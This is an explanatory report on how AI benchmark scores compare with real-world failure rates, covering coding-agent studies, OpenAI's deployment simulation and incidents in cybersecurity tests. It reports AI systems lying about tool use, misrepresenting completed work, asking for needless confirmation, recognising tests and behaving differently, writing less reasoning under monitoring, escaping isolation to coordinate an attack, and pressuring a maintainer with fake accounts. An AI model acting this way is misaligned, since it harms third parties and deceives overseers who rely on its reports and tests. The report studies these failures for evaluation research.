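METR fitted a straight line to each set of scores by the models' release dates. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the benchmark scores, which would mean a widening gap. But the result depends heavily on the analysis:

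| Analysis | Average gap, in points | Widening per year, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| No adjustment for human patches | 34.9 | 15.5 (4.6) |
| Leading models only, without GPT-5 | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx only | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest only | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

The average gap is large in every row, but the trend isn't stable. Its main estimate is statistically significant only at the 10 percent level and falls by more than half when GPT-5 is excluded, and in scikit-learn the gap seems to be shrinking. METR calls the evidence suggestive for these reasons. The standard errors also don't account for the choice of models, and five models are too few to settle the question.

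A gap measured in percentage points also grows when models pass the tests on more problems, even if maintainers reject the same share of passing patches. The oldest model passed the tests on 30 problems and the newest on 63. If maintainers had rejected 42 percent of passing patches from both, which is the average after adjustment, the gap would have grown from about 13 to 28 points, or about 12 points a year. METR's figure of 9.6 points a year is therefore no evidence that passing the tests has become less meaningful.

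The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a much stronger conclusion from the same data, that language models hadn't improved at programming for over a year. It looked only at the acceptance rates and compared three descriptions of them: a rising line, a single step up in late 2024, and a constant rate. It left out one model at a time, fitted each description to the remaining models, and measured the squared error in predicting the missing one. The error was 0.0129 for the line, 0.0117 for the step and 0.0100 for the constant, so the constant predicted best.

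This is too much to conclude from five data points. The scores correspond to typical errors of about 11.4, 10.8 and 10 percentage points, so all three descriptions predict about equally badly. With so little data, the method tends to favour the simplest description even when there is a real trend. The step is especially hard to test because only one of the five models came out before late 2024, and leaving it out removes all information about the earlier level. Acceptance rates also miss some progress, such as the move from patches that fail the tests to patches that are merely untidy. The post does show that the data are compatible with flat acceptance rates through 2025. According to its postscript, newer models may have improved.

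### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated the maintainer review with models released since Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is a serious limitation, given how quickly models have changed. The Decoder reports that Joel Becker, a co-author of the study, expects even a tenfold shortfall to close quickly if capabilities keep doubling every three to six months.

The closest substitute is a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 open-source developers wrote for projects they maintain. The developers also wrote the conditions a patch must meet before they would accept it, and tests and language models check whether it does. In June 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8 percent on the full set and 13.4 percent on the 50 hardest tasks.

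This suggests that strong models still fell well short of maintainers' standards in mid-2026, at least on difficult work. It can't show whether METR's gap has changed, because the tasks are different and no maintainer read the individual patches. Researchers could get closer to an answer by keeping the tasks and adding review standards as a second set of tests. *SWE-Gate* (2026) does this with requirements that reviewers raised in real projects, and reports that many working patches violated those requirements.

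### What happens after code is accepted

Developers usually propose a change as a pull request, and the change becomes part of the software when someone merges it. If it later causes trouble, developers may revert (undo) it or write a fix. Either could serve as a sign of failure in real use.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer with AI. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, and by the end of the study the company was labelling about 90 percent of them as AI-written. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and AI-written changes didn't seem to be followed by unusually many bug fixes.

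This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, particularly because human review declined sharply. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39 to 21 percent. If AI had been producing many more serious faults, we would expect more of them to be merged and later reverted. But someone has to notice a fault before reverting it, and the researchers acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. The company's logs also don't record which model a developer used, so nobody can match the results to benchmark scores.

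Public projects provide more data, but the results depend on what researchers count. Two studies used AIDev, a collection of pull requests by coding agents on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) looked for signs of a revert within 90 days of a merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a fault in the original within 30 days.

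| Agent | Reverted (Kraishan) | Fixed (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 6.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Code | 10.5% | 3.2% |
| Cursor | 11.4% | 5.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | 12.5% | 3.5% |
| Devin | 14.5% | 3.7% |

Codex has the lowest revert rate and the highest fix rate. The studies cover somewhat different projects, and Claude Code's fix rate comes from only 63 pull requests, but the way each study defines a revert or a fix probably matters more. Kraishan counted revert-style messages on the file the pull request changed most, so some of the reverts may have undone a different change to that file. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues had a language model check whether each fix addressed the specific change, and people who rechecked a sample agreed with 90 percent of the fixes it identified. Their measure seems better for counting failures, although it misses faults that nobody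 fixed.

Agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing a fix compared with human changes in the same projects (confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The absolute difference was small, with 3.7 percent of agents' changes needing a fix against 2.3 percent of human changes. Agents and humans may also have worked on different tasks.

The same dataset can give different answers depending on how it is analysed. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tested 22 ways of comparing Devin's code with human code across projects. Of these, 15 show that developers modified Devin's code sooner when the analysis treats every line as independent evidence, but only 3 do when it allows for lines in the same project tending to change together.

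None of these studies counts outages. The AIDev comparisons group results by product, and a product can switch models without changing its name, so the results can't be matched to benchmark scores by model version.

### Matching merges to model versions

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by default adds the model's name to the changes it helps write, so those changes can be matched with the model's benchmark scores. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7.8 million code changes with Claude Code's signature from GitHub. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the model names to match pull requests with scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type.

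On 12 June 2026, three days after Claude Fable 5 was released, a US export-control directive cut off access to it for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 69.2 percent on SWE-Bench Pro against Fable 5's 80.0 percent. Hua compared 297 of these users with 8,908 developers who had never used Fable 5. Access to the stronger model raised the share of pull requests merged within a week by only 1.4 points (confidence interval −1.4 to 4.3). Across five ordinary model upgrades, each of which raised the benchmark score by at least 5 points, the share changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2).

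Hua concludes that higher benchmark scores didn't lead to more finished work, but merging is a weak test of this. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developer who opened the pull request did 95 percent of the merging, and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. Developers were already merging about 95 percent of their pull requests before the upgrades, so the rate had little room to rise. Reverts were too rare to be a useful measure, with 18 around the upgrades among roughly 15,000 pull requests.

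The automated checks that projects run on new code are more informative because they resemble the benchmark's tests. The share of pull requests that failed at least one check changed by 0.3 points after an upgrade (−1.4 to 2.0). Hua suggests that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a model can get much better at the benchmark's harder problems without failing less often in use.

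Hua's data connect a benchmark score with real use of the same model, but the two can't be compared directly because failing hidden tests is a different failure from leaving one's own pull request unmerged. Independent maintainers would need to review a random sample of each model's merged code and judge its benchmark patches by the same standard.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, because their tests are either too strict or let incomplete work pass. OpenAI has withdrawn its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark in place of SWE-bench Verified. If the estimate is right, a model that scores 80 percent must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks, so some of Fable 5's lead may come from tasks that don't measure coding ability properly.

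## Chat assistants: forecasting failure rates before release and checking them afterwards

OpenAI has measured the same failures both in tests and in real use for ChatGPT, which none of the coding studies did. In June 2026 it published forecasts of how often new models would misbehave, together with the rates it found after release. Its earlier figures on mental-health conversations gave only the percentage by which failure rates fell in real use, not the rates themselves.

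### How deployment simulation works

OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. Pick random user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in an environment that resembles the real product.
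3. Run an automated audit of these replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of failure and apply it to the simulated replies. The share that fails is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real replies and compare the two rates.

Suppose someone asked the old model to look up a company's revenue. The new model gets the same question, with the same conversation before it, and a grader checks whether the model falsely claims to have searched.

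The forecast is a benchmark failure rate and the later measurement is a field failure rate, both counted per reply. The two rates use the same model version, definition of failure and grader, and the task mix should be similar because the test tasks come from recent use.

The researchers applied the method to the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. They used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of failure, of which eleven concern harmful replies, such as hateful content or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's output or claiming to have finished a task. GPT-5 Thinking graded replies in all 20 categories.

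Each of these failures is rare. The most common one for GPT-5.4 was "fabricated facts", where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. It occurred in 322 of every 100,000 replies.

### Compared with a benchmark of difficult prompts

For nine of the harmful-content categories, OpenAI already had a benchmark called Challenging Prompts, which it uses in launch decisions. It consists of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, so it is the nearest thing in the study to a traditional benchmark. The researchers checked whether each method correctly predicted that a failure would become more or less common with the next model. These are some of the published results:

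| Failure and release | Real use, per 100,000 replies | Challenging Prompts, share failed | Simulation, per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 38.0 → 17.8 | 15.9% → 2.1% | 37.9 → 27.6 |
| Hate, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 17.8 → 39.0 | 2.1% → 5.7% | 14.3 → 25.1 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing, GPT-5 to 5.1 | 35.2 → 19.7 | 1.8% → 4.1% | 26.1 → 14.3 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 to 5.2 | 53.0 → 88.7 | 6.6% → 3.9% | 56.2 → 37.8 |
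| Extremism, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0% → 0% | 0.8 → 1.3 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.2 to 5.4 | 13.2 → 11.4 | 7.7% → 0% | 19.7 → 12.0 |

The benchmark and the simulation both tracked the fall and later rise in hateful replies. For violent wrongdoing, benchmark results got worse while results in real use improved, and only the simulation predicted the direction correctly. Both methods were wrong about sexual content. A developer who looked only at the benchmark might have thought that GPT-5.4 had stopped helping with non-violent wrongdoing, when the rate in real use had barely fallen.

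The real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts did so in 7. Across all 27 cases, including small changes that are hard to tell from noise, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The two methods disagreed in only five of the 13 cases, and the simulation was right each time. Three of the five concern extremism, where the benchmark recorded no failures by any model and so couldn't predict a change in either direction. Without the extremism cases, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the benchmark in 7 of 10. The extremism cases also rest on few real failures. GPT-5.1's rate of 2.0 per 100,000 corresponds to about four replies in its sample. The simulation is probably better at predicting direction, but its score of 92 percent against the benchmark's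 54 percent makes the advantage look more certain than it is.

The published table also gives each model's failure rate on Challenging Prompts and in real use, by category. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7 percent of the benchmark prompts about sexual content, around 60 times its rate in real use. The ratio was about 330 for harassment and about 1,200 for graphic violence. But for extremism and non-violent wrongdoing, the benchmark rate was zero, below the rate in real use. Most of the large ratios must come from task mix, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty and most real conversations give the model no occasion to write anything hateful or violent. Because the ratios vary so much between categories, no single correction could turn the benchmark scores into estimates of failure rates in real use.

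The researchers tried correcting the benchmark scores separately for each category. They fitted a line, on logarithmic scales, between the benchmark scores and real rates of the three earlier models, then used it to turn GPT-5.4's score into a forecast. Three points are very few for fitting a line. For non-violent wrongdoing, the correction turned a score of zero into a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the actual rate was 11.4 and the simulation had forecast 12.0. The simulation was closer than the corrected benchmark in six of nine categories.

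### Compared with assuming that nothing changes

A developer could also skip the simulation and assume that the new model will fail as often as the old one, a forecast that proved hard to improve on.

The researchers scored both forecasts by log loss. If p is the forecast failure rate and q is the share of real replies that failed, then:

loss per reply = −[q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)]

The loss is lowest when the forecast p equals the true rate q. For rare failures, forecasting half the true rate adds about 0.19 × q to the loss. That error adds 100 times as much loss for a failure with a rate of 300 per 100,000 as for one with a rate of 3 per 100,000, so the score depends mostly on the common failures.

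The simulation had a lower loss than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average loss was slightly higher. The researchers tested whether the simulation was better overall by taking the difference in loss for each category and trying every possible combination of plus and minus signs. The simulation did at least as well as its actual result in about 66 percent of the combinations (p = 0.66), so there is no evidence that it was better.

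| Failure, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

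Three categories largely determine the result. The simulation gained a lot by predicting that lies about tools would triple, and lost about as much by predicting that fabricated facts would halve when they rose. It then lost more on calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. OpenAI forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. The gains and losses in the other 17 categories nearly cancel out. Because the result depends so heavily on three categories, the test could easily have missed a moderate advantage for either method.

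The researchers point out that the simulation did better where rates changed a lot. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation's estimate was closer than the previous rate in 8. This comparison favours the simulation because it includes only categories where the previous rate was wrong. Before release, the developer doesn't know which categories will change that much.

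OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 combinations of category and release, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Using the previous model's rates as the forecast works about as well. For GPT-5.4, those rates were also off by a median factor of about 1.5, and their correlation with the actual rates was 0.87, against 0.88 for the simulation. The correlations are high mostly because some failures are much more common than others in every model.

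The simulation seems useful as a warning. A developer would want to know before release that lies about tools were going to triple, and couldn't learn this from the previous model's rate. However, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would almost disappear, when it was about to triple.

### Forecasts that changed after release

OpenAI publicly registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. The researchers say nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. They then found and corrected two mistakes in their comparison.

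| Version of the analysis | Against the previous model's rate | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | Better in 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

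Both corrections weakened the result. One fixed an error in the forecasts from Challenging Prompts, which made that baseline stronger. The other changed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts from 74 per 100,000, a copying error, to 267.7. The wrong number had made the previous-rate forecast look far worse than it was. The paper states that the final comparison with Challenging Prompts is no longer confirmatory, even though p is below 0.05.

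The revised forecasts seem to be a fair test of the improved method, since they were made without knowledge of the outcomes. But only the March forecasts existed when OpenAI decided to release the model, and they weren't significantly better than either alternative. In its public summary, OpenAI simply calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered.

The GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were retrospective, and only four of the 13 large changes in the comparison of directions belong to GPT-5.4. The simulation predicted the direction of all four correctly, and Challenging Prompts predicted two.

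### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the product faithfully. To separate these causes, the researchers ran GPT-5.4 a second time, on conversations that people had actually had with GPT-5.4. That gives three rates:

- A: GPT-5.4 simulated on conversations from GPT-5.2 (the forecast)
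- B: GPT-5.4 simulated on its own conversations
- C: GPT-5.4 in real use

The forecast error is A/C, which equals A/B × B/C. The model and the simulated environment are the same in A and B, so A/B reflects the change in conversations. B and C use conversations from the same period, so B/C reflects the difference between the simulation and the real product. The two ratios can cancel out, for example if the old conversations produce twice as many failures as the new ones but the simulation misses half of the real product's failures.

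The environment was the larger problem for the worst forecasts. With a perfect environment, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the 21-fold error on calculator hacking. This makes sense for a failure that involves a browser, because the model can only misuse a tool in the simulation if the tool works there much as it does in ChatGPT. The researchers suspect the main cause was a difference between their software for generating replies and ChatGPT's. They have since fixed this difference but haven't published new forecasts to show how much the fix helped.

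Tools are harder to reproduce when an agent edits files or sends requests to other computers. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is supposed to predict. OpenAI therefore used another model to simulate the tools, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. A judge based on GPT-5.4 then compared a real session with a simulated one and tried to identify the real one. It chose wrongly 11.6 percent of the time when the simulating model lacked the extra information, and 49.5 percent of the time when it had all of it, which is about the error rate expected from guessing.

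A simulated session that looks real to GPT-5.4 could still produce more or fewer failures than a real one. Comparing failure rates gives more direct evidence, and OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4's simulated and real rates in these coding sessions were roughly within the margin of error. The paper also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but no results from after its deployment.

Failure rates also varied from week to week for the same model. For the median category, this variation was larger than the difference between one release and the next. Changes OpenAI made to the model's standing instructions may explain some of it. A failure rate from real use therefore needs to be reported with dates as well as the model version. OpenAI's researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

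### Can the model tell that it is being tested?

Benchmarks can also mislead because models recognise them. To measure this, OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 full transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or a test. Separate monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for thoughts about how it was being graded or overseen.

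| | Real use | Simulated deployment | Tests for scheming | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 0% |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 29.1% |

In the other four groups of benchmark tasks, GPT-5.2 classified 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts as tests. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to write a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

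The simulation looks almost the same as real use on these measures, which is one of its clearest advantages, but a model might still be able to tell the two apart. A stricter test would show the model a real and a simulated version of the same conversation and ask which is real. OpenAI did this for the coding sessions but not for chats, and a later model may notice more than GPT-5.2 did.

Recognising a test when asked is also different from thinking about it during the test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Counting disclosures can therefore greatly underestimate awareness.

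Newer models seem to think about tests much more often. In December 2026, AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, based on its pre-release testing of models. As the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96 percent of runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. Neither result can be compared directly with OpenAI's 0.018 percent for real use, since the models, tasks and measures all differ. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Neo Research also found test awareness in two Chinese models, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

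### What test awareness does to a pair

Recognising a test only distorts the benchmark failure rate if the model then behaves differently. Write r for the share of test tasks that the model recognises:

benchmark failure rate = r × (failure rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (failure rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model cheats on 34 percent of tasks it takes for real work and 7 percent of tasks it takes for tests. If it recognises half of the benchmark tasks as tests, its cheating rate on the benchmark is 20.5 percent. If the next version recognises all of them, that rate drops to 7 percent. Users who give it the same tasks as real work still see cheating 34 percent of the time, so the gap has doubled from 13.5 to 27 points, even though the model appears more honest on the benchmark.

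The two cheating rates come from a small experiment in the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), which used a task designed to encourage shortcuts. Adding one line that described the environment as part of an agent behaviour benchmark reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent. Fable 5.1's rate hardly changed, from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work very tentative. The 34 percent isn't a field failure rate, because the task was artificial and the model may have suspected a test even without the added line. The results show that two versions of a model can react very differently to the same cue.

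*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Marius Hobbhahn of the evaluation company Apollo Research, reports an effect in the same direction. Removing a model's awareness of the test increased covert harmful behaviour, and adding awareness reduced it. These results suggest that benchmarks will make models that are aware of being tested look safer than they are.

But in an OpenAI study, *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), all six models did worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. The study compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in the two settings. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions moved its success rate in opposite directions.

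This may explain the apparent conflict. A model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might continue despite a warning because it infers that the evaluator wants the task finished. The line in peralice's experiment also stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, not just that this was a test. If Hsu and Arnesen are right, knowing how often a model suspects a test isn't enough to correct its score, or even to tell whether the score is too high or too low.

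Developers rarely publish the data needed for such a correction. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal activity. They linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of the transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Comparing behaviour in tests with behaviour in matched real situations would answer this. Hsu and Arnesen say OpenAI is starting to track the difference.

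A model's awareness of being tested can also affect the grader. Many of OpenAI's graders for dishonesty read the model's reasoning, and a fabricated fact is defined as one that the reasoning contradicts. If a model stops writing down its doubts, the measured rate of fabrication falls even if its answers are just as wrong. 凤凰网 reports an OpenAI finding that agents write much less reasoning when told they are being monitored. If models write less reasoning in tests than in real use, the grader will miss more failures in the tests.

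This problem is likely to grow. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable. AISI found that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the best earlier model it tested. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's post, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some properties that make monitoring possible are weakening faster than they expected.

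### A version that outsiders can run

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's recent conversations. To test whether outsiders could make similar forecasts, its researchers repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Contributors got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for agreeing to the release of their anonymised chats.

The researchers regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of these WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat forecasts also correctly identified which of two models would have the lower failure rate 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. These results are better than might be expected from conversations two or three years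 old, but the forecasts are too inaccurate to detect a small change between releases.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that the errors varied more than the averages suggest. Covering 95 percent of the forecasts required a range of about 11 times in either direction. Forecasts based on WildChat were least accurate for six categories connected with tools and longer tasks, including lies about tools and false claims of finished work. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and 3 percent were only a greeting. Sheahan and Carroll report errors in these six categories about 37 times those in the others. They also report an average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, including these six, so the two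 figures can't use the same measure of error.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from the grader, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, a category that depends on whether the model's reasoning contained doubts that its answer left out.

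They also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts, with GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. They could compare the ranking of 11 of these models with one from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. But both rankings come from tests, and without real failure rates from the other companies, nobody can tell whether WildChat forecasts work as well for their models as for OpenAI's, whose older models wrote the replies in the collection. OpenAI's judge may also favour OpenAI's models, though switching to an older OpenAI judge barely changed the ranking.

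An outside researcher can use WildChat to produce benchmark results for any model with public access, but the matching data on failures in real use still has to come from the company that runs the assistant.

### What the published rates cover

The rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. OpenAI left out users who don't let it use their conversations to improve its models, as well as business accounts, Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. Someone with a sensitive question may be more likely to use a Temporary Chat, so the true rates for some categories could be higher. The main forecasts also exclude Codex and the programming interface that other companies use to build products on the models.

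A language model decided what counted as a failure for both the forecast and the later rate in each pair. If it misses the same share of failures in both, the forecast can match the later rate almost perfectly while both are far too low. To correct for this, people need to check a sample of its decisions.

OpenAI also doesn't expect the simulation to measure failures that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, which excludes many of the most serious ones. The audit for new kinds of failure found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, and the researchers conclude that no new kind of misalignment occurs in more than roughly 3 per 100,000 replies. That conclusion assumes that the audit would detect anything that appears at least 10 times in the 700,000 conversations. The only evidence for its sensitivity is that it would have caught calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, a fairly common failure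 that OpenAI already knew about.

These are all rates of bad replies, not of harm. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with violent wrongdoing in about 16 of every 100,000 replies. To estimate the harm from those replies, researchers would have to find out what people did with them, much as the researchers in Kenya followed up the clinics' patients.

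## Rare and severe failures: replaying incidents and extrapolating from tests

The failures people worry about most are often too rare for OpenAI's deployment simulation to measure. Researchers may see such a failure only once, or not at all before release. To estimate how likely it is, they can replay an incident many times in a simulated copy of the setting, or extrapolate from small failure probabilities they measure in tests.

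### Why one incident gives no rate

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined the attack. These counts are approximate because METR lacked data on some of the activity and relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts.

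Dividing 700 by 1,200 gives 58 percent. If OpenAI launched 30,000 agents, dividing 700 by that number gives 2.3 percent. Neither figure shows how likely the next experiment is to end in an attack, because the agents influenced each other. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They shared ideas, and one agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, 9 had received work traceable to that agent.

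Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that move together:

effective number of observations = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them. The 1,200 agents count as 1,200 independent observations if ρ is 0, about 10 if ρ is 0.1, and one if ρ is 1. Nobody can estimate ρ from one event, but with this much coordination the agents probably count as close to one observation.

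One incident is very weak evidence of how often a failure occurs, even with perfect exposure data. If an incident has happened once in a year of constant use, the true average could plausibly be anything from one every 40 years to more than five a year.

The choice of exposure, meaning which transcripts to count as opportunities for failure, adds to the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests. Anthropic found three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and the fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other cases as severe.

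Three cases in 141,000 transcripts is a rate of one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The first rate is more useful because most of the 481 million transcripts probably gave the model no way to reach an outside system. But all four cases came from tests the same partner built, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so they aren't independent.

### How AISI replayed its own incident

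The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July 2026. It ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most severe case, Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

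Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 runs involved Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model. Nine of 43 is 21 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 10 to 36 percent. This rate comes from tests, so it isn't a field failure rate, even though real people were affected. AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the safeguards that come with Anthropic's general-release models. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

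Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, turned the most severe case into a test. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work and continue from the summary. The AISI researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 acted against the maintainer and removed wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then did the following:

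1. Add between 0 and 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet was real.
2. Let a model continue the task for up to 50 turns, with another model inventing the responses of its tools, so that nothing reaches the real internet.
3. Record whether the model continues the attack, which includes preparing for it.
4. Separately, ask the model whether an attack would harm a real person.

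They ran this 225 times on each of ten models, and the models continued the attack in 42 percent of the runs.

Telling Mythos 5 that the target was real made no measurable difference. It continued the attack in all 25 runs even with all 16 statements in the summary. Yet when asked, it usually answered correctly, with about four statements, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack reduced attacks to 3 of 25 runs.

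Two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) and three other Claude models (Mythos 5.1, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5) also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm someone. Opus 5.5 never attacked. Nearly all these models would have scored very well on a benchmark made of direct questions. But the result depends partly on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and behaviour in just three models.

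### A hundred similar situations

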